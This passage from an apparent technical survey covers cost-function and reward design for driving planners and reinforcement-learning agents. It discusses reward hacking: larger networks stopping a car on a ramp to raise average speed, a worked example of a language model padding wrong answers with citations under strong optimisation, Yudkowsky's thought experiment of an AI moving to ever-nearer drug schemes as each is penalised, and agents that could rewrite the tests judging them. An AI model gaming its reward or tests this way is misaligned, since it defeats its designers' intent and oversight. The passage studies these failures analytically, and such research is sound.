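| All | 12,147 | 88.3 | 89.4 | 89.1 |

The hand-designed map did slightly better overall, but the learned map did much better on the hard scenes. Qiu and colleagues conclude that each map suits a different part of the distribution. Hard scenes make up about 8% of the benchmark. If each map's average scores on the hard scenes and on the other scenes stayed the same, the learned map would have the higher overall average once hard scenes made up more than 11 or 12%.

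The grouping may exaggerate the difference between the maps. WoTE averaged 24 in the hard scenes, where changing its choices has more room to help than to hurt, and 97 in the easy scenes, where changes can hardly help. A map that merely changed WoTE's choices more often would tend to show the same pattern. The learned map may still evaluate hard scenes better, but a fair test would need to define difficulty without using WoTE's score.

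Some of the printed figures also conflict. The learned map's three group scores average about 88.8 when weighted by the number of scenes, but the reported score for the whole set is 89.1. In the hard scenes, the hand-designed map scores 15 points above WoTE overall but slightly below it on staying on the road and making progress. The learned map's advantage over the hand-designed map in hard scenes is clearer because it also appears in these separate scores. The learned map scores 67 for staying on the road and 40 for progress, compared with 41 and 13 for the hand-designed map.

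### Bad weights or another part of the planner

A planner can have good weights and still crash. To blame the weights, an engineer would have to show four things:

1. The car had detected the hazard.
2. Its forecast of the other road users was good enough.
3. A better trajectory was among the options it considered.
4. The cost function gave a worse trajectory a lower cost.

If one of the first three conditions fails, changing the weights may not help.

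In Look's experiment, UniAD's planner and the best textbook planner used the same perception, so some failures can be traced to planning. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the textbook planner completed the route, so the perception was good enough for a safe drive. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and the experiment cannot show whether perception or planning was responsible. In the remaining 20, the textbook planner did not hit a car but also failed to finish. It left the route in turns more often than UniAD's planner did, partly because UniAD's road map often missed the branch the car had to take.

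UniAD did not predict that another car would turn towards the planner's car, so the cost function compared trajectories as if that car would go somewhere else. A heavier collision weight would not correct the forecast, although a larger safety margin might sometimes help. In the textbook planner's worst losses to UniAD's planner, UniAD's planner drove faster and had already passed when the other car arrived, while the textbook planner was still in its way.

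Distelzweig and colleagues found another effect of poor forecasts when they tested a hybrid of PDM-Closed and their learned policy. Like PDM-Closed, the hybrid assumes that other road users will keep their speed and direction. In interactive traffic, its scores gradually fell when it simulated the policy's suggestions more than one second ahead. The researchers attribute this to the forecasts, which leave out how other drivers would respond and so make the planner too cautious. But when Dauner and colleagues removed forecasting from PDM-Closed altogether, its score on ordinary scenarios fell from 92 to 86.

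PDM-Closed's 15 proposals include no lane changes. When all of them score zero, the hybrid planner uses alternatives from the learned policy. On the interactive set with rule-based traffic, this raised the share of goals reached from 24.8% to 66.7% and reduced at-fault collisions from 1.7% to 0.5%. The hybrid scores the 15 proposals in the same way as PDM-Closed, so much of PDM-Closed's poor result came from its limited options.

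One caveat about the size of that improvement is that the hybrid chooses among the policy's suggestions with the same formula that the benchmark uses to grade it. Additional manoeuvres are useful only if the planner can also select the good ones. On interPlan, where simulation was too slow to score the suggestions this way, the hybrid took the policy's most likely action and scored only 43.2, compared with 41.7 for PDM-Closed.

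The speed-search planners that barely accelerated on HUGSIM are the clearest case of bad weights in these studies. Their weights were tuned for closeness to recorded drives, and with those weights the car did not drive far enough by itself. Even this evidence would be stronger if Look had retuned the planners on separate HUGSIM scenarios and shown that the problem disappeared.

"Brittle" therefore describes some complete planners with hand-written cost functions better than it describes their weights. PDM-Closed does badly when traffic requires manoeuvres it doesn't have, but that is little evidence of how well its function ranks the manoeuvres it does have. Hand-written functions transferred better than learned planners in some tests but not others. PDM-Closed lost less on interPlan, and the best textbook planners did better on HUGSIM, but this advantage didn't hold in the hard scenarios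 in nuPlan-R.

A hand-written cost function has an advantage on a new street when its features keep their meaning there. Two cars that would occupy the same place at the same time will collide in any city, so a planner can check for this without having seen the street. Weights that trade speed against comfort or closeness to a path are not guaranteed to suit a new street, because their best values can depend on the starting speed, the traffic and how the designers scored the tuning runs.

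## Weights tuned with one optimiser and used with another

Designers judge weights by the behaviour they produce with a particular optimiser, so the weights they keep also compensate for that optimiser's weaknesses. A better optimiser can therefore produce worse behaviour with the same cost function on the same road.

Suppose a car is behind a tractor that drives at half the car's preferred speed, so every second of following adds half a second of delay. The cost is w·T + R, where T is the delay in seconds and R is the risk of overtaking. Following has no risk. Overtaking causes no delay, but its risk is 6 on a clear straight and 30 before a blind bend, all of it in the first four seconds. The designer wants the car to overtake on the straight and follow before the bend.

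The first planner adds up costs over only 4 seconds, so it counts 2 seconds of delay for following. With the weight on delay, w, set to 1, the car never overtakes. The designer raises w to 4, and the car then behaves correctly in both places. Later the team installs a planner that adds up costs over 20 seconds, so it counts 10 seconds of delay for following.

| Planner | Weight w | Cost of following | Clear straight (overtaking costs 6) | Blind bend (overtaking costs 30) |
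|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 1 | 2 | Follows | Follows |
| 4 seconds | 4 | 8 | Overtakes | Follows |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 40 | Overtakes | Overtakes |
| 20 seconds | 1 | 10 | Overtakes | Follows |

The 20-second planner estimates the delay better than the four-second planner, but with the weight tuned for the four-second planner, it overtakes before a blind bend. The four-second planner needs a weight between 3 and 15, and the 20-second planner needs one between 0.6 and 3, so no weight works for both.

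Incomplete search can hide a bad weight too. If a planner only generates paths on the road, a bad weight on pavement driving has no effect until someone adds paths that cross the kerb. In reinforcement learning, a collision penalty low enough for an unskilled agent to learn with is too low once the agent drives well.

### The best reward for a limited agent

In the tractor example, the weight of 4 was the right choice for the four-second planner, even though it overstated how much the designer minded delay. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, give a general definition of this kind of "right choice". It has four ingredients: an agent A with a fixed way of learning, a set of reward functions that A could use, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores A's whole history h. F plays the part of the intended objective. The optimal reward function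 is the one that gives the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises the average of F(h), where h is what happens when A learns from r

This definition does not require r* to resemble F. It also depends on A, so a different agent can have a different r*.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating stops the agent being hungry for one step, which adds 1 to its fitness. It cannot eat while thirsty, and after a drink it has a 10% chance at each step of becoming thirsty again. Drinking adds nothing to fitness. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each with a value for every combination of hunger and thirst, and the best one was:

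| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward per step if it is not thirsty, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on hunger alone also gave a hungry agent more reward when it was not thirsty, and performance peaked at a difference of 0.04. Some functions kept the agent's thirst quenched for much longer, but they made this so rewarding that the agent didn't eat often enough.

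Each agent had 75,000 steps to learn and eat. Its algorithm, Q-learning, estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state, and with unlimited experience it would find the best behaviour for any of these reward functions. The bonus for drinking therefore made up for the limited learning time. Singh and colleagues also used the learning rate and amount of exploration that worked best for each reward function, so poor settings do not explain the result.

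In the doctoral thesis *The Optimal Reward Problem*, Sorg (2011) separates the designer's reward, which evaluates the agent, from the agent's reward, which guides its behaviour. A designer who wants a chess program to win might also reward it for taking the queen, because wins are too rare to learn from easily. Sorg argues that such a change helps only if the agent is limited, because an agent that could perfectly maximise any reward would do best by the designer's standard if it maximised the designer's own reward.

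*Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* covers limits that come from short planning depth, crude representations of the world and the choice of learning algorithm. For short planning depth, a common alternative to changing the reward is to add an estimate of what happens beyond the planning horizon. In the tractor example, the four-second planner could add 8 seconds for the delay that it doesn't simulate. It would then make the same choices as the 20-second planner with w = 1, and the team could drop the estimate when it installed the new planner.

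*Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, by Sorg, Singh and Lewis, compares the two approaches. According to Sorg's thesis, changing the reward worked better for a variety of planners, in environments that included the board game Othello. This favours changing the reward if the planner will stay the same. If the team expects to replace the planner, the separate estimate has the advantage of preserving the meaning of the weights, which the comparison doesn't measure.

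### Ranking 5,196 rewards under different settings

Experiments are needed to find out how much the best reward depends on the optimiser. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning and found that 92% had used trial and error to design their most recent reward function. They then used a version of the same task, which they call Hungry Thirsty, to test what such tuning can do.

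Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the score is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry. A reward function again consists of four numbers, written here in the order hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, and neither. Booth and colleagues took the numbers from a list of nine values between −1 and 1 and removed functions that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each function and added up the scores over all of training. They then repeated the experiment with one setting changed.

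One of the settings was the discount factor, which acts like a planning horizon. A reward 16 steps away keeps 85% of its value with a factor of 0.99, but less than 3% with a factor of 0.8.

They compared the two rankings with Kendall's τ to see whether the same functions did well each time. This is the same as the trajectory alignment coefficient described earlier, except in how it handles ties, and a value of 0 means no relationship. They also compared four learning algorithms. Three (PPO, A2C and DDQN) use neural networks and train slowly, so here the researchers used only 107 functions written by people.

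| What changed | Functions | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| PPO to DDQN | 107 | −0.04 |
| A2C to DDQN | 107 | −0.01 |
| A2C to Q-learning | 107 | −0.08 |
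| DDQN to Q-learning | 107 | −0.06 |

If there are no ties, a τ of 0.07 means that about 53.5% of pairs of functions kept their order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance. Some of this disagreement is probably noise, because each score is an average over only ten agents and functions of similar quality can swap places by chance. The scores also cover the whole of training, so a function ranks lower if it takes longer to produce good behaviour.

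Booth and colleagues checked the largest differences with many more runs, and noise does not explain them. Across 1,000 runs with each discount factor, agents trained on the function [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps not hungry at 0.8 and about 13,000 at 0.99. Another function, [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], at first scored 232,055 with DDQN and only 107 with A2C. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000. The gap was still large, although it shrank by almost half, as one would expect when retesting an extreme case.

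The plain score, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C. A reward tuned for one algorithm can therefore be worse for another than the plain score. This also makes some published comparisons hard to trust. If researchers tune a reward with their own algorithm and then test a second algorithm on it, the second algorithm may do worse because the reward doesn't suit it.

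### Thirty experts tune four numbers

Booth and colleagues also watched 30 people design a reward for this task. The participants were mostly graduate students at four American research universities, and all had studied reinforcement learning in depth or used it in research. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings, with a $10 bonus for the ten best agents. The first 12 worked on a 6-by-6 grid and struggled, so the other 18 got a 4-by-4 grid.

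The researchers first tested the submitted rewards without the learning algorithms. They used an exact method to compute near-optimal behaviour for each reward and checked whether that behaviour scored as well as near-optimal behaviour for the plain score. 83% of the rewards passed when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 47% passed when the two were as far apart as possible.

One participant's reward on the smaller grid was [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], so an agent that stays at the water and drinks gets 0.5 per step. If it goes to the food, it can eat for about ten steps before it becomes thirsty, which earns up to 5 points more than ten steps of drinking. It then has to walk back thirsty, earning 0.55 points less per step than it would by drinking. If the food is 3 steps away, the agent loses 1.65 points on the walk back and the trip is worth making. If the food is 9 steps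 away, it loses 4.95 points and has a 61% chance of getting thirsty before it arrives, so the best behaviour is to stay at the water and go hungry. These figures ignore discounting.

A better learning algorithm would not have helped, because even near-perfect optimisation of the failing rewards led to the wrong behaviour. A weak algorithm could even hide such a fault for a while, if it happened to learn the trip to the food before it learned that drinking earns more reward.

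Participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average. To measure overfitting, Booth and colleagues took the 22 people who had tried more than one reward and whose final reward passed in the easiest layout. They retrained agents on all their rewards with standard versions of PPO, A2C and DDQN. For 15 of the 22 (68%), a reward the person had rejected beat the final one by at least 20,000 steps with at least one algorithm.

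This threshold is fairly low, since 20,000 steps over 5,000 episodes is 4 steps per episode, out of 200. A typical participant had about three rejected rewards and the researchers tried three algorithms, which gave a rejected reward roughly nine chances to win. Participants had no reason to care about other algorithms, because the bonus depended only on the one they submitted. The 68% is best read as a sign that overfitting was common in this setting, and the exact figure would change with the threshold.

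Notes on what participants said as they worked suggest that a main cause of the invalid rewards was rating each state by how good it seemed on its own, for example by giving 1 to the best state and −1 to the worst. Most participants (83%) did this. An agent adds up rewards over time, so a mediocre state that it can stay in forever can be worth more than a good state that it has to keep travelling to. Only 30% of participants mentioned this. Nearly all (97%) also added shaping, although any of the available algorithms could learn from the plain score.

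These results all come from one small grid, which Booth and colleagues list as a limitation. They also had an exact score to compare rewards with, which a designer of driving rewards usually lacks. On the other hand, a reward with four numbers leaves little room for overfitting, less than one with a dozen terms.

### When a stronger agent does worse

The Hungry Thirsty experiments show that changing the optimiser matters, but they don't show whether a more powerful one gives worse results. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. For each task they also wrote a "true" reward that the agents never saw, then trained neural networks of very different sizes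 on the flawed rewards.

In one traffic task, cars join a motorway from a ramp. The true reward depends on average journey time, but the flawed reward uses average speed. Small networks learned to merge, while larger ones stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 19 cars on the motorway slow to 20 metres per second to let one car in at the same speed. The average speed is then 20 metres per second. If the merging car stops on the ramp instead, the other 19 can drive at 25 and the average rises to 23.75, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

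For five of the nine rewards, larger networks got a lower true reward. In four of those cases, the true reward fell abruptly, with a qualitative change in behaviour at some network size.

| Flaw in the reward | Rewards tested | True reward fell | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights on the right features | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong or missing feature | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Feature measured in only part of the road network | 1 | 1 | 1 |

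Wrong weights were the least harmful kind of flaw in this small sample, with only one failure, caused by too small a penalty on lane changes. Network size is only one measure of an agent's strength, though. In Riverraid, putting too little weight on smooth movement did no harm as networks grew, but the true reward eventually fell when the researchers trained an agent for longer.

These counts don't measure how often real rewards fail, because Pan and colleagues added the flaws deliberately. Two of the five failures also depend on a debatable choice of true reward. In the insulin task, the larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more of the drug, which counts as a failure only if the patient cares mainly about cost. In the pandemic task, the larger network imposed restrictions early and kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. It scored worse because the true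 reward also included a penalty for the political backlash to restricting people before many were visibly ill.

The traffic result is more worrying for a designer who tunes by watching behaviour. With a small network, that designer would have seen cars merging, and the flawed and true rewards can rise together until the change. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two rewards, and in most cases it was positive even when the agent was exploiting the flaw. They also tried to detect bad agents automatically by comparing their actions with those of a smaller agent that people had checked. Every detector did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

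### Many-term driving rewards at a larger scale

A more powerful training run can also fail by getting stuck. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found this with Roach, a popular reinforcement-learning planner for the CARLA driving simulator. Its reward adds up terms for speed, position and direction, each comparing the car's behaviour with what hand-written rules would do.

The researchers changed the mini-batch size, the number of recorded steps averaged in each update. Larger batches make updates less noisy and let many computers share the work. The table gives driving scores from 0 to 100, averaged over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs.

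| Reward | Batches of 256 | Batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route progress) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With large batches and the Roach reward, the car stood still on many routes, where it earned high rewards for position and direction. When training ended, it had just begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so longer training might have helped. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that noisy updates had previously helped the agent get past this behaviour. If so, the Roach weights had worked partly because the updates were noisy.

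The stationary car earned less of the written reward than a moving one could have, whereas the networks driving the cars on the ramp earned more of it and behaved worse by the true reward. An engineer can tell these failures apart by comparing the written return under the old and new optimisers. If the return rose while the driving got worse, the function ranks behaviours wrongly. If it fell, the optimiser may be failing to learn from a function that ranks them well.

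The Roach reward gave the car points for standing still at red lights, which last a long time in CARLA. Some agents learned to wait through the short green phase and collect the points for the next red light.

Jaeger and colleagues replaced the sum with a simpler formula:

reward = route progress × penalty factors − T

Progress is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each factor is normally 1 and is lower while the car breaks a minor rule such as the speed limit. A collision or red-light violation ends the drive and subtracts T = 1. With this reward, the score rose from 31 after 10 million training steps to 64 after 300 million steps with batches of 16,384. A rule-based planner scored 73, but it receives information about upcoming hazards that a real car would not have.

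A simple reward can still contain a poor trade-off. Under this formula, a car that crashes halfway scores 50 − 1 = 49 and one that never moves scores 0, so the function fails the crash-versus-parked check that Knox and colleagues applied to earlier rewards. Jaeger and colleagues kept T small on purpose, so that an unskilled agent would not score worse by driving than by staying parked. Their results are good evidence that this reward is easier to optimise at scale, but weaker evidence on whether it balances progress against crashes sensibly.

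### Small errors under strong optimisation

A reward can be almost exactly right on average and still fail badly when an optimiser searches hard enough, because the average depends on how often each kind of behaviour appears in the data, and the optimiser changes that frequency.

A language model's reward, for example, can combine several hand-chosen terms. Suppose an answer earns 1 point for being right and, to encourage references, 0.01 for every source it cites. Before training, half the answers are right and half are wrong, and hardly any cite sources. But one in a thousand is a wrong answer with 150 citations, which scores 1.5. The citation term adds an average of just 0.0015 points per answer, so the reward would look nearly perfect in a check on a typical sample.

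Suppose training multiplies the share of each kind of answer by exp(λ × reward) and rescales the shares to add up to 100%. The number λ measures how strongly training pushes towards a higher reward.

| λ | Right | Wrong, no citations | Wrong, 150 citations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 2 | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.5% | 0.88 |
| 5 | 97.0% | 0.7% | 2.4% | 1.01 |
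| 10 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.9% | 1.11 |
| 20 | 2.2% | 0.0% | 97.8% | 1.49 |

The average reward rises with each row of the table, while the share of right answers rises and then collapses. A designer who picked the weight of 0.01 with λ = 5 would have seen an excellent model and had no reason to expect that more training on the same reward would ruin it. Counting at most five citations would fix this fault, since a padded wrong answer would then score 0.05, but such faults are hard to find before optimisation exposes them.

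### A theorem about fixed objectives

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that for a sufficiently capable agent in a complex world, nobody could fix all such faults in advance. Their argument concerns consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes regardless of how the agent brought them about.

In their model, a designer has a true reward for every outcome, between −1 and 1, and gives the agent a written reward. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected written reward. They compare the result with two baselines:

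- **An uninformed policy.** The agent acts without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. A robot with an untrained network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
- **An uninformed reward.** A fully capable agent maximises a reward that has nothing to do with what the designer wants. It might rearrange the world in ways that suit nobody. V is the average true reward that results from the best such function, and σ is its standard deviation.

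Marklund and colleagues call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold S, which lies between V + σ/2 and the value of the best uninformed policy. Their first theorem gives the least information that the written reward must contain about the true one to stay at or above S:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(S, V + σ/2)

Here p is the attainability. Each outcome has an average chance that a capable agent could bring it about if it tried, and p is the highest of these chances. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. With S = 0.5 and V + σ/2 = 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits.

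The requirement is large because of the factor 1/p. Any one good outcome that the written reward identifies may be impossible in the world the agent is in, so the reward has to identify about 1/p of them before one is attainable. If p is one in a thousand, the reward needs about 2,300 bits, and if p is one in a billion, it needs 2.3 billion. Six weights stored as 32-bit numbers hold 192 bits, so by this formula they could not be enough once p falls below about 1.2%, unless the choice of features supplied the rest.

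The proof assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the reward of one outcome doesn't help predict the reward of any other. This fits some uses of hand-written functions poorly. A cost function with sensible features works because outcomes resemble each other. For example, hitting a pedestrian is bad on every street. A second theorem allows for this by grouping outcomes so that rewards are the same within a group and independent between groups. In this version, p is the chance of reaching some outcome in a given group.

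Marklund and colleagues argue that p would often still be tiny, using the example of an agent that maintains an energy company's software. They assume that the outcomes within a group are either all attainable or all unattainable, which isn't true of driving. A capable planner can nearly always bring about some safe arrival, even though it can almost never bring about one exact sequence of traffic. If p for safe arrivals is 0.9, the bound is only 2.6 bits. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect catastrophe from a car that can only steer, accelerate and brake. It is more relevant to agents with a huge range of actions, such as those that can rewrite the tests used to judge them.

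Tuning breaks another of the theorem's assumptions, that the written reward contains no information about the environment beyond what follows from the designer's wishes. Someone who adjusts weights after watching the system on real streets puts such information into them. The theorem also assumes that the reward stays fixed while the agent acts. Marklund and colleagues suggest that updating the reward as the agent works could reduce the risk, but they leave the conditions for this to later research.

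Their third theorem is more encouraging. It shows that if an agent's policy has to stay close to harmless, uninformed behaviour, even a reward with very little information can help the agent improve on that behaviour. The proof relies on the same kind of trade-off as in the table of λ values, where moderate pressure gave the best answers. Developers already limit optimisation in this way when they stop training early or penalise a language model for moving far from its starting point.

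The theorem shows that a suitable λ and a suitable reward exist, but not how to find them. In the citation example, the average written reward can't be used to decide where to stop, because it is still rising when the answers get worse. Someone has to check the answers directly, and do so again whenever the optimiser becomes stronger.

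## Designing for scenarios that have not been met

When a tuned system fails in a new scenario, engineers usually add a penalty to the cost function for whatever went wrong, rerun the old tests and release the new version. This fixes that failure, but the optimiser may then find another unwanted option that has no penalty.

### Patching after each failure

Suppose a lorry blocks a street for 60 seconds. The designer wants the car to wait, but the cost function counts only delay, and the car has three faster options. Each time the car takes one of them, the designer adds a penalty of 100 for that option.

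| Penalties so far | Cheapest option | Delay (s) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Mount the pavement | 2 |
| Pavement | Drive along the cycle lane | 5 |
| Pavement, cycle lane | Cut through a petrol station | 9 |
| Pavement, cycle lane, petrol station | Wait | 60 |

All three unwanted options have a low cost because they get the car past the lorry quickly. Penalising one of them leaves the cost of the others low, so the optimiser switches to the next one.

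Eliezer Yudkowsky's article *Nearest unblocked strategy*, on the AI alignment website Arbital, gives this problem its name. In the article's main example, programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy. At first it tells jokes and helps with household chores, but as it becomes more capable, it plans to give people heroin. When the programmers penalise that, it plans to use cocaine instead. After they penalise forcing drugs on people in general, it plans to pay humans to do it, and later to advertise heroin so that people take it voluntarily. Each new plan changes the last one just enough to avoid the latest penalty. At times the patches seem to have worked, until the AI's range of options grows again.

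The story is a thought experiment, so it gives no evidence of how often real systems behave this way. Arbital points to a similar pattern among people. When a law bans a profitable practice, they often replace it with a close variant that barely complies. A commenter on the article agreed with the basic argument but expected sensible developers to avoid such designs, because a goal with a growing list of exceptions looks hopeless from the start. That may be true of very capable AI systems, but adding penalties after failures is normal practice for driving functions.

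### When patching works

In the lorry example, three patches were enough because the car had only four options. PDM-Closed, the planner that compares 15 proposals, would need at most 14 patches in any one scenario. A planner that can choose any path has no such limit. For instance, if the pavement penalty starts at ten metres, the car can drive 9.9 metres on the pavement.

Arbital gives two games as examples where the problem should not arise. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who wants to keep a program out of the centre square can check every other square and confirm that none is equivalent. Chess has too many positions for that, but its rules define a win exactly, so the designer does not have to keep patching the definition of a good result.

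Some driving terms can be defined as exactly as a win in chess. A collision means that two objects touch, so no manoeuvre can do the harm of a collision without meeting the definition. But "inconsiderate driving" has many variants, and a penalty on one is likely to lead to another. Patches therefore last longer when they measure the harm itself. In the lorry example, a single penalty for leaving the lanes meant for cars would have replaced all three patches.

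Another approach is to list what the system may do instead of what it may not. Arbital recommends this for advanced AI, and the drivable-area gates in driving benchmarks already work this way. A car that scores zero anywhere off the mapped road will not drive through a petrol station, even if no designer thought to forbid it. It also will not use an empty pavement to get around a fallen tree, so the list rules out good options that nobody thought of too.

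Software can also learn the patches. Hatgis-Kessell and Bhamidipaty (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start with a hand-written reward and ask people which of two trajectories they prefer. An algorithm uses the answers to learn a correction that it adds to the reward for particular steps. They point out that a hand-written reward can produce very poor behaviour and still need corrections at only a few steps. On a set of benchmarks where agents exploit flawed rewards, their method did better than learning a whole reward from preferences and needed far fewer comparisons. This suggests patching can converge when the system keeps returning to the same kinds of scenario. But the correction still comes from trajectories people have compared, so a hazard missing from all of them can remain unpenalised.

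### Gaps in a contract

Economists have studied a similar problem in agreements between people. Nearly all real contracts are incomplete, meaning that they do not specify what should happen in every situation. Suppose a customer hires a courier to deliver a parcel by noon. The contract has no term against driving across a neighbour's flower bed, but the courier knows not to do it. If the two sides disagree about something the contract left out, a court can supply the missing term from law and custom.

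A cost function also has gaps, but an optimiser cannot use law or custom to fill them. It treats a feature with no term as having a weight of zero, so crossing the flower bed adds no penalty. A priority ordering has the same problem because it includes only the rules that someone wrote.

One research goal is therefore to build AI that can fill gaps in an instruction as people do, by connecting the instruction with the norms around it. Language models may know some of these norms, but in the Gran Turismo experiments a language model's comments were a poor substitute for a person's.

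### The written function as evidence

A different way to handle the gaps is to work out which parts of a cost function the designer had reason to get right. This is the idea behind inverse reward design, the method that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for Alice's robot and the lava. The robot treats the written function as evidence of what the designer meant, and takes into account the scenarios for which the designer wrote it. The steps are:

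1. Record the written weights v and the scenarios that the designer had in mind.
2. Work out how a system with those weights behaves in those scenarios, and add up its features. Call the average totals f(v).
3. For many possible sets of intended weights w, calculate how good that behaviour would be.
4. Give each w a probability, which is higher if v was a good choice for a designer who meant w.
5. In a new scenario, choose an option that does well under all the plausible weights.

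The fourth step needs a model of how designers make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer usually picks a function that leads to good behaviour, and picks worse ones with exponentially lower probability. For rewards, where higher is better, the likelihood of the written weights is:

P(v | w) = exp(β · w·f(v)) / Z(w)

The number β measures how reliable the designer is. Z(w) adds up the same exponential for every function the designer could have written, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, which is the probability of each w after seeing v:

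P(w | v) ∝ P(v | w) · P(w)

P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing v. For costs, the exponent has a minus sign.

The earlier function T + a·P is an example, with T for delay and P for closeness to people. The designer tested it in two scenarios and set a = 10, which makes the car pass a parked car and slow down for a pedestrian at the kerb. Suppose the intended weight is 1, 10, 30 or 60, each equally likely beforehand, and β is 1. The possible weights produce three combinations of behaviour, and suppose the functions the designer could have written are split evenly among them. The last column shows the result of applying each weight to the cyclist scenario, which the designer never tested.

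| Intended a | Likelihood | Posterior | Cyclist: squeeze past / wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.6% | 3.7% | 1.5 / 20.2 |
| 10 | 88.1% | 42.8% | 15 / 22 |
| 30 | 98.2% | 47.7% | 45 / 26 |
| 60 | 11.9% | 5.8% | 90 / 32 |

The posterior gives a weight of 30 a slightly higher probability than 10, the weight the designer wrote. The method in effect puts most of the probability on the compatible weights, which include both 10 and 30, and leaves a little for weights outside that range in case the designer made a mistake.

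A car that uses the weight as written squeezes past the cyclist, because that has a cost of 15 and waiting has a cost of 22. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a sample of weights from the posterior and choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. If the sample contains all four weights, the worst-case cost is 90 for squeezing past and 32 for waiting, so the car waits.

Planning for the average of the posterior is simpler, but it ignores the uncertainty. Suppose no test varied the pavement feature, so in the lorry scenario its weight is equally likely to be 0, 2 or 10 per metre. The average is 4, so driving 10 metres along the pavement with a 2-second delay costs 42. Waiting costs 60, so the car mounts the pavement. In the worst case, mounting the pavement costs 102, so a worst-case planner waits.

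The worst case depends heavily on which weights are sampled. If the sample includes 60, passing the parked car could cost 12, while waiting always costs 10. The car therefore waits there too, even though the designer had tested that scenario and wanted it to pass. A sample of 10 weights has a 45% chance of including 60, and a sample of 100 almost certainly includes it. A higher β would make such weights rarer, but only by assuming that the designer makes fewer mistakes.

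A worst-case planner's choice also depends on what each option is compared with. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if one option has a value of zero by definition, the planner picks it unless another option is better under every sampled weight. In their tests, the planner did best when the value of the average behaviour from the original scenarios was set to zero, which encourages the robot to do something familiar. Finding the worst weights separately for each step also worked better than finding them once for the whole trajectory, probably because no single sample then had to contain the worst case for every kind of terrain.

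### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid where a robot has to reach a target. The designer wrote the reward for maps that were 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. The researchers measured how often the robot entered lava when it followed the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design with worst-case planning.

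| Version | What the robot can measure | Result with inverse reward design |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar lava | An indicator for each terrain, including lava | Avoids lava |
| Disagreeing sensors | Terrain readings from two sensors | Enters the misleading cells less often |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers for each cell, with no lava indicator | About as good as the first two |
| Classifier output | A label of dirt, grass or target for each cell | Clearly worse |

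In the first version, the original maps contained no lava, so the posterior includes weights that penalize lava heavily, and the robot goes around it.

The second version is an example of features that always varied together. Both sensors identified every terrain correctly in the original maps, so the designer could have relied on either. In the test maps, one sensor read lava as grass and the other read it as the target. A robot that follows the written reward literally may head for the lava if the reward relies on the sensor that reads it as the target. The cautious robot goes to a cell that both sensors identify as the target.

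The third version is more realistic because the designer forgot that lava might exist and built no indicator for it. Each terrain produced its own pattern in the 50 numbers, and the designer fitted a reward to 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target. Lava produced a different pattern, so some weights would penalise it without changing the robot's behaviour in the original maps. The method gave these weights about the same probability as the designer's, and the robot avoided the lava without having a label for it.

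When a classifier labels each cell first, much of that information disappears. If it mistakes a lava cell for the target, the robot treats that cell as a good place to go. If a map has five lava cells and each has a 10% chance of being mistaken for the target, there is a 41% chance that at least one will be. The literal robot also did worse in this version. The researchers add that the inference became harder because it had to reproduce the original behaviour using labels that are not a linear function of the observations. Many driving systems also plan with a classifier's outputs, so this weaker result matters more for them than the other three.

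### What caution costs

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids anything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They suggest that the robot ask its designer about unfamiliar features instead of always avoiding them.

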